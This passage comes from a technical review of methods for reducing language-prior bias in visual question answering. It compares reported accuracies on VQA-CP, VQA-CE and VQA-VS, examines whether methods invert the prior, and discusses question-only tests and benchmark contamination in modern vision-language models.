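LMH gains about 12 points on VQA-CP v2 and LMH with CSS gains about 19, but both gain less than half a point on the counterexamples. RUBi loses accuracy on both the counterexamples and the easy questions. LMH with CSS loses the most accuracy, dropping 14.61 points on easy questions and 9.97 overall. RandImg, which has no practical purpose, does slightly better on the counterexamples than any of the three methods.

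The gains are too small to rank the methods. With 63,298 questions, an accuracy of 34% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of questions alone, and Dancette and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs. When they replaced the detector's labels with human annotations of the objects, LMH's gain shrank to 0.05 points and CSS's gain became a loss of 0.50 points. RUBi's loss was almost unchanged at 1.72 points.

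They also repeated the test on the original 2015 dataset, where language priors are stronger. LMH gained 1.09 points on the counterexamples there, which suggests that it helps somewhat more when the priors are stronger. But RUBi lost 7.84 points and RandImg lost 0.62.

### Conflicting scores on VQA v2

The score of 53.55% for LMH with CSS is more than six points below the 59.91% in the CSS paper. Scores in other papers also differ. The comparison below adds scores from *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* and two papers on other debiasing methods, *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (2021) and *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022). All scores are overall accuracies on the VQA v2 validation set with UpDn as the main model.

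| Source | RUBi | LMH | LMH with CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues' code | – | 56.35 | – |
| CSS paper | 50.56 | 61.64 | 59.91 |
| Liang and colleagues | – | – | 55.50 |
| Dancette and colleagues | 61.88 | 61.15 | 53.55 |
| *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* | 58.19 | 56.35 | 53.15 |
| *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* | – | 56.35 | 56.98 |
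| *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust Visual Question Answering* | 52.83 | 61.28 | 58.91 |

The last CSS score is for CSS+, the refined version, whose published score is 59.96%. The three LMH scores of 56.35% also match on every answer type, so two of them are presumably copies of the first.

Most of the difference between the reported CSS scores comes from yes/no questions. The CSS paper reports 73.25% on them, *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* 65.90%, and *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* 61.20%. On "other" questions, the three scores are within two points of each other. Yes/no accuracy on a balanced dataset depends heavily on how strongly a method discourages the common answer, so small differences in training could have large effects.

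Several such differences are possible. Chen and colleagues' released code gives a training command only for VQA-CP. By default, it sets the entropy penalty to 0.36 for every dataset, a weight that Clark and colleagues had tuned on the VQA-CP test set. According to the appendix to *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, there was no released CSS model for VQA v2, so other researchers had to train their own. Chen and colleagues' code also measures accuracy after each of 30 epochs. If accuracy falls late in training, reporting the best epoch would give a higher score than reporting the last.

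The choice of epoch can't easily explain the similar disagreement about LMH. Si and colleagues, who built VQA-VS, chose the epoch by in-domain validation accuracy, and LMH still scored only 56.89% on their in-domain test. Papers may be using two different versions of LMH. Those that report about 61% on VQA v2 and give a breakdown for VQA-CP v2 also report about 44% on VQA-CP v2's number questions, whereas Clark and colleagues' code gives 31%. This doesn't settle the question for CSS, but its published 59.91% is higher than all four reruns of the original method, so it is safer to treat that figure as the top of a range.

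The low RUBi scores may come from a difference in implementation. Chen and colleagues' code includes a version of RUBi for UpDn that applies a sigmoid to each masked logit, whereas the original uses softmax. With a sigmoid, most wrong answers need strongly negative logits to get low scores. Multiplying these logits by a small mask value moves them towards zero, which raises the scores of wrong answers the mask should suppress. For example, a logit of −5 gives a score of 0.007, but a mask of 0.1 turns it into −0.5, which gives 0.38. If the 50.56% in the CSS paper comes from this version, it is weak evidence about the original RUBi.

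*Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* also reports accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, which the original LMH and CSS papers do not. LMH scored 58.38% overall and 67.17% on yes/no questions, while CSS scored 53.89% and 55.72%. In the tests by Teney, Kafle and colleagues, random answers drawn from the training frequencies scored 70.10% on held-out yes/no questions, and answers drawn from the inverted frequencies scored 55.36%. LMH is below the training-frequency baseline, and CSS is almost level with the inverted one. This is strong evidence that both methods inverted the prior, whichever VQA v2 score is right.

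### How VQA-VS separates nine kinds of shortcut

VQA-CE combines all its rules in one test, so it can't show which kind of shortcut a method has reduced. Si and colleagues built VQA-VS, short for "varying shortcuts", with nine OOD test sets. They merged the VQA v2 training and validation data and split the examples at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. They labelled every example with nine "concepts", one for each kind of shortcut. The example concepts in the table come from a question about the colour of a vase.

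| Shortcut | Example concept | OOD test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | what color | 23,816 |
| Keyword | vase | 27,730 |
| Keyword pair | vase, flowers | 14,358 |
| Question type and keyword | what color, vase | 17,630 |
| Object | potted plant | 38,423 |
| Object pair | potted plant, vase | 42,806 |
| Question type and object | what color, potted plant | 27,484 |
| Keyword and object | vase, potted plant | 17,447 |
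| All three | what color, vase, potted plant | 9,249 |

For each kind of shortcut, Si and colleagues grouped the test questions by concept and kept the rare answers in unbalanced groups, with the same thresholds as GQA-OOD. Question types come from the dataset's annotations. To choose a keyword, they computed the association between each remaining word $w$ in the question and the correct answer $a$:

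$$MI(w, a) = \log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\, f(a) / K}$$

Here $f$ counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and $K$ is the total number of examples. The fraction is the number of times the word and the answer occur together, divided by the number expected if they were unrelated. Suppose that "banana" occurs in 200 of 100,000 questions and "yellow" is the answer to 1,000. If they were unrelated, we would expect them to occur together twice. If they occur together 100 times, the ratio is 50 and the score is 3.9. The same formula selects the key object from 81 annotated object types.

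Because the formula uses the correct answer, it favours words that point to that answer over words that might lead a model to a wrong one. If the question is "What color is the banana on the grass?" and the answer is "green", the keyword is probably "grass". The question then joins a group where "green" is a common answer, so the keyword test may leave it out, even though "banana" is the word likely to lead a model to answer "yellow". Si and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels contain many errors compared with human annotation.

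The question-type set also differs from VQA-CP in that a method may gain nothing by swapping "yes" for "no". In an invented example, 1,000 questions of the type "is this a" have 480 "yes" answers, 480 "no" answers, and two each for 20 other answers, such as "painting". The normalised entropy is only 0.31, so the group counts as unbalanced even though "yes" and "no" are equally common. An average answer occurs about 45 times, so "yes" and "no" count as frequent and only the other 20 answers are in the OOD set.

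### Results on the nine test sets

Si and colleagues selected each model by its in-domain validation accuracy and averaged the results over four training runs. SSL is Zhu and colleagues' method, which pairs questions with random images. BAN is a stronger attention model, and LXMERT is a pretrained transformer. LMH's bias-only model takes the question type as input. LMH-L uses the whole question instead, and LMH-V uses only the image. All values are percentages.

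| Test set | UpDn | LMH | LMH-L | LMH-V | SSL | BAN | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43 | 33.36 | 31.42 | 31.77 | 31.41 | 33.75 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 | 45.23 | 44.35 | 43.97 | 46.64 | 51.95 |
| Keyword pair | 56.06 | 54.76 | 56.57 | 55.62 | 54.74 | 58.36 | 64.17 |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29 | 53.23 | 56.10 | 54.96 | 53.81 | 57.11 | 63.22 |
| Object | 33.39 | 33.72 | 32.19 | 33.12 | 32.45 | 34.56 | 37.69 |
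| Object pair | 41.31 | 41.39 | 39.96 | 40.74 | 40.41 | 42.45 | 46.40 |
| Question type and object | 46.45 | 46.15 | 45.37 | 46.17 | 45.53 | 47.92 | 53.54 |
| Keyword and object | 54.29 | 51.14 | 54.39 | 53.80 | 52.89 | 56.26 | 62.46 |
| All three | 56.92 | 54.97 | 57.37 | 56.87 | 55.42 | 59.77 | 67.44 |
| Mean of the nine | 46.80 | 45.85 | 46.51 | 46.38 | 45.62 | 48.53 | 53.70 |
| In-domain test | 65.20 | 56.89 | 64.01 | 64.67 | 64.81 | 66.32 | 72.21 |
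| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.01 | 47.12 | 40.69 | 57.59 | 39.73 | 47.19 |

Averaged over the nine sets, every debiased version of UpDn does worse than plain UpDn. LMH improves on three sets, with its largest gain, 0.93 points, on the question-type set. Its small gain on the object set may have the same source, since about half of that set's questions are also in the question-type set. Because of such overlaps, the average doesn't summarise nine independent tests.

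RUBi was tested on S-MRL, its original main model. A second comparison includes LPF, a later method that reduces the weight of training examples that a question-only branch can answer. A higher number after "LPF" means a stronger reduction.

| Model | Question type | Keyword | Mean of the nine | In-domain test | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 27.33 | 39.80 | 42.65 | 62.03 | 37.23 |
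| S-MRL with RUBi | 21.79 | 36.32 | 38.73 | 59.09 | 48.08 |
| UpDn | 32.43 | 45.10 | 46.80 | 65.20 | 41.57 |
| UpDn with LPF-1 | 29.92 | 43.07 | 45.03 | 62.73 | 52.07 |
| UpDn with LPF-5 | 28.51 | 41.82 | 43.31 | 54.72 | 55.67 |

RUBi raises accuracy by almost 11 points on VQA-CP v2 but lowers it by 5.5 on the question-type set. Strengthening the reduction in LPF improves its VQA-CP score but worsens all its others. Si and colleagues conclude that keeping models from learning frequent examples is a solution specific to VQA-CP and harms reasoning in general. They left out CSS and *MUTANT* because both explicitly change the training distribution, so there is no VQA-VS result for CSS.

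Model selection also affects the comparison. When Si and colleagues chose the epoch by OOD test accuracy, as was usual on VQA-CP, SSL scored 47.32% and UpDn 47.08%. When they used in-domain validation data, SSL fell to 45.62% and UpDn only to 46.80%. When they used separate OOD validation data, SSL was again slightly ahead, with 47.22% against 46.96%. SSL's small advantage therefore depended on selecting with OOD data. Si and colleagues also suggest measuring robustness by the gap between in-domain and OOD accuracy, but this measure has the same weakness here as on GQA-OOD. LMH has a smaller gap than UpDn, 11.0 points against 18.4, although it is less accurate on both kinds of data.

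LXMERT beats UpDn on all nine sets, by 6.9 points on average. This lead may overstate its advantage, because its pretraining data included questions from VQA v2. However, ViLBERT also improves on VQA-CE, by more than five points. Si and colleagues attribute LXMERT's advantage to better joint representations of images and text. They also varied the share of examples with common answers in UpDn's training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. Accuracy on common answers levelled off once they made up about 30% of the data, while accuracy on rare answers kept falling as that share grew. Rare examples evidently help with common answers too, so collecting more of them might achieve what reweighting does not.

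### The LMH variants and the choice of bias

LMH-V scores 40.69% on VQA-CP v2, more than 11 points below LMH and slightly below plain UpDn. A researcher who relied on VQA-CP would therefore choose LMH over LMH-V, even though LMH-V does better on the broader VQA-VS test, with a mean of 46.38% over the nine sets compared with 45.85% for LMH.

LMH-V still scores below UpDn on all nine sets, including the two that concern objects, so it isn't a good debiasing method. It probably does better than LMH because it changes the main model less. Answers are hard to predict from the image without the question, and the image-only network that Dancette and colleagues trained scored just 23.70% on VQA v2. When the bias-only model predicts so little, the main model still has to learn almost everything, and LMH-V's in-domain accuracy is only half a point below UpDn's. Another reason for its failure on the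 object sets, according to Si and colleagues, is that the biases in raw visual features differ from those in annotated object types.

The effect of the bias-only model's input is clearer in LMH-L, whose bias-only model sees the whole question. LMH-L beats UpDn on all five sets that involve keywords, by 0.10 to 0.81 points, but loses about a point on the question-type set, where LMH gains. LMH and LMH-L therefore each help a little with shortcuts close to those their bias-only models can learn, but neither helps in general.

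### Whether these tests blame methods for the wrong shortcuts

Someone defending RUBi or LMH could reply that both methods target the language prior, so a test of other shortcuts is not evidence against them. Clark and colleagues wrote that LMH is for biases that have already been identified. On this view, LMH's failure on object shortcuts is unsurprising because it wasn't designed to handle them.

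The reply is fair for the object sets of VQA-VS and partly fair for VQA-CE. But the counterexamples in VQA-CE also contradict most language priors. A question-only network scores 44.12% on the whole validation set and 11.59% on the counterexamples, so a model that stopped relying on the question alone should improve on them at least somewhat.

The four language-only sets of VQA-VS test that reply more directly. LMH's bias-only model captures exactly the shortcut behind the question-type set, but LMH gains only 0.93 points there, compared with more than ten on VQA-CP v2. It loses between 1.1 and 2.1 points on the other three. RUBi loses accuracy on both language-only sets for which Si and colleagues report its results, even though its branch receives the whole question and can learn keywords as well as question types.

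The answer is incomplete because VQA-VS keeps the natural priors of VQA v2, which Goyal and colleagues had already weakened by pairing images, so a method has less to correct than on VQA-CP. The rare answers in the question-type set also include few cases of "yes" or "no", so a method might reduce a real yes/no prior without affecting this score. For "other" questions, though, the two tests give similar results. LMH's gain on these questions in VQA-CP v2 was only 1.7 points in Clark and colleagues' own results, much closer to its 0.93-point gain on the question-type set than to its headline improvement on VQA-CP.

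## Later debiasing methods and what they were tested on

Researchers kept proposing debiasing methods after Teney, Kafle and colleagues published their critique in 2020. To avoid the same criticism, a method has to gain accuracy without inverting the prior, and its developers have to test it in a way that would expose inversion. A method is probably inverting the prior if its yes/no accuracy on held-out VQA-CP training questions falls below 70.10%, the accuracy of answers drawn at random according to their training frequencies. Plain UpDn scored 79.45% on the same questions.

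### CF-VQA: subtracting the effect of the question

RUBi and LMH discard their bias-only models after training. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu and colleagues keep the question-only branch and subtract its effect at test time. Their method, CF-VQA, gives each candidate answer three scores: $z_q$ from the question alone, $z_v$ from the image alone and $z_k$ from both together. One way to combine them is the sum rule:

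$$h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k)$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined score and of the two single-input branches. At test time, the model computes the combined score a second time as if it had no image, replacing $z_v$ and $z_k$ with a learned constant $c$ that is the same for all answers. It then ranks the answers by the difference:

$$\mathrm{TIE} = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c)$$

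TIE stands for "total indirect effect", a term from causal inference. Niu and colleagues treat the language prior as a direct effect of the question on the answer. Subtracting this direct effect should leave the effect that passes through the combination of question and image. Keeping the question-only branch should also preserve the useful context that RUBi loses.

The formula puts common answers at a disadvantage. Suppose that $c = 0$ and that $z_q$ is 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no". Because $h$ can't exceed zero, TIE for "yes" can't exceed $-\log \sigma(2) = 0.13$, however clearly the image supports it. For "no", $z_v + z_k = 0.5$ already gives a TIE of 0.43. "Yes" can still win if the image is evidence against "no", but in ambiguous cases the formula favours the answer that was rare in training.

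The alternative "harmonic" rule multiplies the three sigmoids to get $Z = \sigma(z_q)\sigma(z_v)\sigma(z_k)$ and sets $h = \log \frac{Z}{1+Z}$. With $e = \sigma(z_v)\sigma(z_k)$ and $b = \sigma(c)^2$, the difference becomes

$$\mathrm{TIE} = \log \frac{e}{b} + \log \frac{1 + \sigma(z_q)\, b}{1 + \sigma(z_q)\, e}.$$

The first term no longer depends on the question score, and the second always lies between −0.69 and 0.69, so this rule should remove most of the prior without strongly inverting it.

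The published results fit this analysis. All values are percentages, and the held-out questions come from the VQA-CP training set.

| Version | VQA-CP v2 test | Test, yes/no | Held-out | Held-out, yes/no | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, on UpDn | 49.74 | 74.81 | 65.47 | 79.09 | 63.73 |
| Sum, on S-MRL | 55.05 | 90.61 | 57.86 | 66.24 | 60.94 |

On VQA-CP, the harmonic version scores 12 points above plain UpDn in the same code (37.69%), and it matches plain UpDn on held-out questions. The sum version has a higher VQA-CP score, but its held-out yes/no accuracy is below that of random draws. The two versions also use different main models, so the combination rule may not explain the whole difference. In the published table, the rows for the other two pairings of rule and main model appear to have their test scores swapped, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

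Niu and colleagues also tried subtraction on Learned-Mixin. With the best constant, accuracy rose by over eight points, but training with their loss did not find that constant, so anyone using it would have to choose it by test accuracy. They tested CF-VQA only on VQA v2 and the two versions of VQA-CP. They also describe failures in which the model gave an overly broad answer, such as "vegetables" for peas, or ignored the image.

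### Introspective Distillation: blending two teachers

In *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, Niu and Zhang try to recover the in-domain accuracy that debiasing costs. They start from a trained debiased model such as LMH and use it as two teachers. The in-domain teacher includes the bias branch in its prediction, and the OOD teacher leaves out the branch's direct effect. A new student model, which is an ordinary UpDn or S-MRL, then learns from a blend of the correct label and the OOD teacher's prediction:

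$$P^{T} = w\, P^{GT} + (1-w)\, P^{OOD}, \qquad w = \frac{L^{ID}}{L^{ID} + L^{OOD}}$$

$L^{ID}$ and $L^{OOD}$ are the two teachers' cross-entropy losses on the example, and $P^{GT}$ is the correct label. The weights therefore differ between examples.

Suppose the OOD teacher gives the correct colour a probability of 0.4 for both a yellow and a green banana, while the in-domain teacher gives it 0.9 for the yellow one and 0.05 for the green one. The weight $w$ is 0.10 for the yellow banana and 0.77 for the green one. The student's target for the correct colour is 0.46 for the yellow banana and 0.86 for the green one. The student therefore learns less from the answer that the prior already predicts, much as in the Greedy Gradient Ensemble.

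The table shows percentage accuracy with and without Introspective Distillation (IntroD).

| Method | VQA-CP v2 test | Test, yes/no | Held-out | Held-out, yes/no | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 52.01 | 72.58 | 58.38 | 67.17 | 56.35 |
| LMH with IntroD | 51.31 | 71.39 | 63.68 | 77.33 | 62.05 |
| CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 53.89 | 55.72 | 56.98 |
| CSS with IntroD | 60.17 | 89.17 | 58.63 | 64.83 | 62.57 |
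| CF-VQA, sum | 55.05 | 90.61 | 57.86 | 66.24 | 60.94 |
| CF-VQA with IntroD | 55.17 | 90.79 | 59.96 | 66.81 | 63.40 |

LMH with IntroD is the best evidence here that a method can remove the prior without inverting it. It scores only about one point below plain UpDn on held-out questions and more than 11 points above it on the VQA-CP test. CSS with IntroD scores 24 points lower on held-out yes/no questions than on those in the test, so the student has presumably learned the inversion from its teacher. Retraining on VQA v2 hides this, so CSS with IntroD looks better than LMH with IntroD if one considers only VQA-CP and VQA v2, where it exceeds 60% on both.

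Niu and Zhang also tested a "hard" variant, in which the student learns each example from either the label or the OOD teacher. After comparing results that included VQA-CP test accuracy, they chose the hard variant for RUBi and the blended variant for the other methods. The student's results on VQA-CP had a standard deviation of at most 0.16 points across five training runs.

*Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* also tests its method, IntroD, on text. In one experiment, BERT was trained on SQuAD questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of the passage. When the answer was elsewhere, plain BERT got 10.95% exactly right, Learned-Mixin 71.31% and Learned-Mixin with IntroD 72.14%. When the answer was in the first sentence, the scores were 77.87%, 77.18% and 79.21%. The appendix adds tests on natural language inference. When the known bias was word overlap,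 IntroD recovered all the in-domain accuracy that Learned-Mixin had lost, but barely changed accuracy on HANS (63.1% to 63.2%). When the bias came from the second sentence alone, IntroD recovered only part of the loss. On one of the two in-domain sets, BERT scored 84.7%, Learned-Mixin 80.2% and Learned-Mixin with IntroD 83.0%. These tests support the claim that IntroD balances in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, but not any claim about using images.

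### Mixed Capacity Ensembles: letting a small model find the bias

LMH requires someone to specify the bias beforehand. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark and colleagues assume instead that biases are simpler than the patterns worth learning. They train a small network $f_l$ and a larger one $f_h$ together, and use the larger one to answer at test time. With $p_y$ as the overall answer frequencies, the combined prediction and the loss are

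$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log f_h + \log f_l + \log p_y), \qquad L = L_{CE}(\hat p) + 0.2\, L_{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\log f_l + \log p_y)\big).$$

The extra loss on the small network encourages it to learn the simple patterns in place of the larger one. To keep the two networks from learning the same thing, training refits a simple final classifier for each network on every batch, so that each predicts the answer as well as it can on its own. If both networks contain the same clue, the ensemble counts it twice and becomes overconfident. The main loss penalises this overconfidence, which pushes one of the networks to drop the clue.

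Simple patterns can also be useful, such as "how many" calling for a number. At test time, the method therefore discards answers to which the small network assigns extremely low probability, then uses the large network to select from the rest.

For VQA, the large network is LXMERT. Clark and colleagues held out 40,000 training questions as an in-domain test set and used 40,000 test questions as an out-of-distribution development set for tuning. The scores are averages over ten runs.

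| Method | VQA-CP v2 test | In-domain test |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57.65 | 76.95 |
| Mixed Capacity Ensemble | 68.44 | 74.03 |
| LMH with the question type as known bias | 70.32 | 70.78 |

Clark and colleagues' ensemble gains 10.8 points on the out-of-domain test and loses 2.9 in-domain, while LMH gains slightly more but loses twice as much. This is a good result for a method that isn't given question types, and both scores come from the same trained model. The paper gives no breakdown by answer type, so inversion on yes/no questions remains possible.

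Clark and colleagues also used out-of-distribution development data to choose the weight of 0.2, though they kept the same value for every task. The method raised accuracy on HANS, a sentence-pair test, from 61.04% to 64.43%. On photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy from 78.42% to 80.01%, but leaving out the independence step gave 80.97%.

The small network combines LXMERT's separate representations of the question and the image. On its own it scores 67% on VQA v2, more than UpDn, so it must capture much more than bias. When Clark and colleagues trained such small networks first and used them as fixed bias-only models, the large network also avoided valid ways of solving the task, and accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

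### Augmentation with new answers

Unlike CSS, *MUTANT* supplies new correct answers. Gokhale and colleagues remove $m$ of $n$ objects from a photograph, fill the gaps with a generative network, and change the answer to "How many?" from $n$ to $n-m$. They also invert an object's colours, insert "not" into yes/no questions, and swap or mask important words. If a masked question no longer has a definite answer, they label it with a category such as "color". They produced about 679,000 examples this way.

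Training UpDn on these examples raised its VQA-CP v2 accuracy from 39.74 to 50.16%. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by four points to 50.14%, more than with LMH or CSS. Gokhale and colleagues then added three training components, including one that restricts answers to those suited to the question type and one that compares predictions for original and altered examples. These raised overall accuracy to 61.72%, almost entirely through yes/no and number questions. Yes/no accuracy rose from 61.45 to 88.90%, higher than the 82.07% the method reached after retraining on VQA v2, which again suggests some inversion.

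With LXMERT, the full method scored 69.52%. Gokhale and colleagues tested this model, trained on VQA-CP, on the official VQA test set without retraining. It scored 67.63% overall and 88.56% on yes/no questions, close to the 89.31% that a plain LXMERT trained and validated on VQA v2 scored on yes/no questions. The similar yes/no scores make strong inversion unlikely for the LXMERT version. This test doesn't measure in-domain accuracy, because the official test set lacks the skewed priors of VQA-CP's training set.

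Kil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering the Unknown Knowns*, took a simpler approach called SimpleAug. They reused existing questions on other training images and derived the answers from object labels:

- For a yes/no question, the answer is "yes" if the image contains everything the question mentions, and "no" if it contains only some of it.
- For a counting question, the answer is the number of annotated objects of that kind.
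- For a colour question, the answer is the colour that the object detector reports.
- For a "what" question, the original answer carries over if the new image contains that object.

The method also swapped near-identical questions between images. It added about 5.5 million examples to the 438,000 originals. The labels are noisy, and in a sample from the four rules, crowd workers judged only 67.6% of the answers correct.

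SimpleAug, by Kil and colleagues, raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.74 to 52.65% on VQA-CP v2 and, unusually for a debiasing method, also from 63.48 to 64.34% on VQA v2. LXMERT's accuracy rose from 48.66 to 62.24% on VQA-CP v2 and from 73.06 to 74.98% on VQA v2. On yes/no questions from GQA, UpDn improved from 56.06 to 56.52%. Kil and colleagues report the best scores they obtained on the VQA-CP test set, so the gains there may be somewhat overstated.

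### The dispute over changing the training prior

Niu and colleagues did not compare CF-VQA directly with these augmentation methods because, they argue, augmentation defeats the purpose of VQA-CP. The benchmark tests whether a model trained on skewed answers can avoid relying on the skew, and extra training examples can remove that skew.

Gokhale and colleagues had addressed part of this before Niu and colleagues raised it. They used no knowledge of the test answers, and they compared answer distributions to show that the altered examples stay close to the training prior. But that comparison covers only questions about numbers, sports and colours. The largest group of altered examples is 237,611 negated questions, and negation swaps "yes" and "no". If a question type has 90 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, negating every question once adds 10 "yes" and 90 "no" answers, which leaves 100 of each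 and removes the prior. A model may be able to recognise the new questions by the word "not", but the overall answer distribution for that question type still changes.

SimpleAug supports the objection more directly. When Kil and colleagues swapped similar questions, they kept only examples whose answer was rare for that question. These examples alone raised UpDn's yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP to 86.56%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell slightly, from 46.05% to 45.47%. In another experiment, UpDn trained without any of the original examples scored 51.60% on VQA-CP, almost as much as with all the data, but the same procedure gave only 39.62% on VQA v2. The augmented labels were therefore too poor to replace real training data, but they were good enough to produce nearly all of the gain on VQA-CP.

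Kil and colleagues argue that augmentation is useful because existing datasets contain only a few questions about each image, so a model misses much of what the image shows. Their added examples also improve results on VQA v2, where the answer distribution doesn't shift, by 0.9 points with UpDn and 1.9 with LXMERT. These modest gains support using augmentation, but they don't make its VQA-CP score comparable with that of a method trained only on the skewed data. Leaving the data unchanged doesn't guarantee a comparable score either, since CF-VQA's sum rule can favour rare answers without any added examples.

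### Evaluation in recent papers

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention*, divide the language prior into three parts: the question type, a keyword, and the combination of the two. Their method, CIBi, replaces words with synonyms and trains the model to represent both versions of the question similarly. It also subtracts the output of a question-only branch that sees partly masked questions:

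$$\log \sigma\big(F_{vqa}(v,q) - F_{qa}(q^*)\big)$$

Here $F_{vqa}$ is the main model's score and $F_{qa}(q^*)$ is the branch's score for the masked question. CF-VQA subtracts at test time, but CIBi subtracts during training and then removes the branch. As printed, the formula would make the main model learn the prior more strongly to compensate for the subtraction, though the code may differ.

Adding CIBi raised VQA-CP v2 accuracy from 47.11% to 49.62% for RUBi, from 55.05% to 57.62% for CF-VQA and from 58.95% to 59.58% for CSS. With CF-VQA, the gain came from number questions, and accuracy on "other" questions fell by 1.3 points. The gain with CSS is about as large as the variation between RUBi's training runs, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much CIBi's results vary between runs. They also show how a training weight affects accuracy on the test set.

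Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, train UpDn on the soft predictions of D-VQA, an earlier debiased model. They also weight each example's ordinary loss by

$$1 - \exp\left(\frac{-\log p^t}{\log p^s}\right),$$

where $p^t$ and $p^s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. They want the student to learn less from examples on which it already outperforms the teacher, since it may be overfitting to them. The printed formula has the opposite effect. If the teacher gives the answer 0.5, the weight is 1.00 for a student at 0.9 and 0.26 for one at 0.1.

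Peng and Wei's method, KDAR, scored 62.86% on VQA-CP v2. They report a gain of 21.38 points over plain UpDn, but the teacher model already scored 61.91%, so distillation and reweighting added about one point. With LXMERT, whose pretraining included VQA v2 questions, KDAR reached 71.33%.

The table compares how the papers tested their methods. "In-domain without retraining" means the VQA-CP-trained model's accuracy on data distributed like its training set.

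| Method | Validation set for VQA-CP | In-domain without retraining | Tests beyond VQA-CP and VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-VQA | 8,000 held-out training questions, used for measurement | Yes | None |
| Mixed Capacity Ensembles | 40,000 questions from the test set, kept separate | Yes | Text, animal photographs, digits |
| *MUTANT* | None described | No, but tested on the official VQA test set | None |
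| SimpleAug | None; best test result reported | No | Yes/no questions from GQA |
| Introspective Distillation | 8,000 held-out training questions, used for measurement | Yes | Text only |
| CIBi (2024) | None described | No | None |
| KDAR (2025) | None described | None described | None described |

Some researchers changed their practice soon after the critique. Niu and colleagues cite it as their reason for holding out training questions, and the papers on the extended Greedy Gradient Ensemble and on GenB added tests on GQA-OOD. But the 2024 and 2025 papers and the September 2025 paper on the GAN-based method returned to the older combination of VQA-CP and a model retrained on VQA v2. Three papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that papers could still be published without the better tests.

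Even papers that report held-out results often rank methods by scores that don't reveal inversion. The Introspective Distillation appendix ranks methods by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on VQA-CP and their accuracy on VQA v2 after retraining. Zhu and colleagues' training on random images comes third of 17, although it is nearly the same technique as the RandImg baseline.

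## Language priors and their correction in present-day vision-language models

UpDn learns its language prior from a few hundred thousand questions and picks its answer from a list of about 3,000. A present-day vision-language model (VLM) writes its answer freely, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually build a VLM by connecting an image encoder to a large language model already trained on vast amounts of text, so its prior reflects far more than the answer statistics of one dataset. For example, the text contains many statements that chickens have two legs, which can influence the answer to a question about a photograph of a chicken.

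### Why VQA-CP does not suit pretrained models

VQA-CP tests a model's resistance to priors only if the model learned its prior from the skewed training set. There is no particular reason to expect a VLM that never trained on this split to favour "tennis", the usual training answer to sports questions, so a high score would show little about its resistance to priors.

Vision-language models may also have seen the test questions in training. About two thirds of the questions in VQA-CP v2 come from the public training set of VQA v2, so a model tuned on that set has probably seen a similar share of the VQA-CP test questions with their answers. Outsiders can't check the training data of many newer models.

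*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) argues that web-crawled training data inevitably absorbs public benchmarks. It reports that merely naming a dataset in the prompt raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that models have learned patterns specific to that dataset. The paper did not examine VQA-CP, so the extent of contamination there is unknown, but it is likely because the benchmark is old and its answers are public.

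### Accuracy without the image

The question-only test remains useful because researchers can run any VLM without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) this way on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Results on older datasets were similar. In tests by Dancette and colleagues on VQA v2, the question-only network reached 69% of UpDn's accuracy.

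Some of the accuracy retained without images is chance, since most of the questions are multiple-choice. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, where random guessing gives 20%. The rest can come from medical knowledge, clues in the wording or leaked test questions, and removing the images can't separate these sources.

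The prompt also affects accuracy when there is no image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. A no-image test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much a model can answer from text.

They also trained a modern counterpart of the question-only network by fine-tuning a text-only language model with three billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every large VLM they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

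Their remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell to 15.4%, which is below chance. The filter itself explains part of the fall, because it removes every question where a model's answer without the image was right. A model that gives the same answer with the image therefore scores zero on the remaining questions, just as a model that follows the prior is bound to fail on VQA-CP.

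### Four phrasings for the same image

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. The "Question-Guided" question is a harder version of the original. The "Subquestion-Guided" question is built from smaller questions about visual details. The "Multi-Signal" question combines the original with subquestions from a longer exchange. The "Vision-Grounded" question is written from the image alone, so its wording does not come from an existing dataset.

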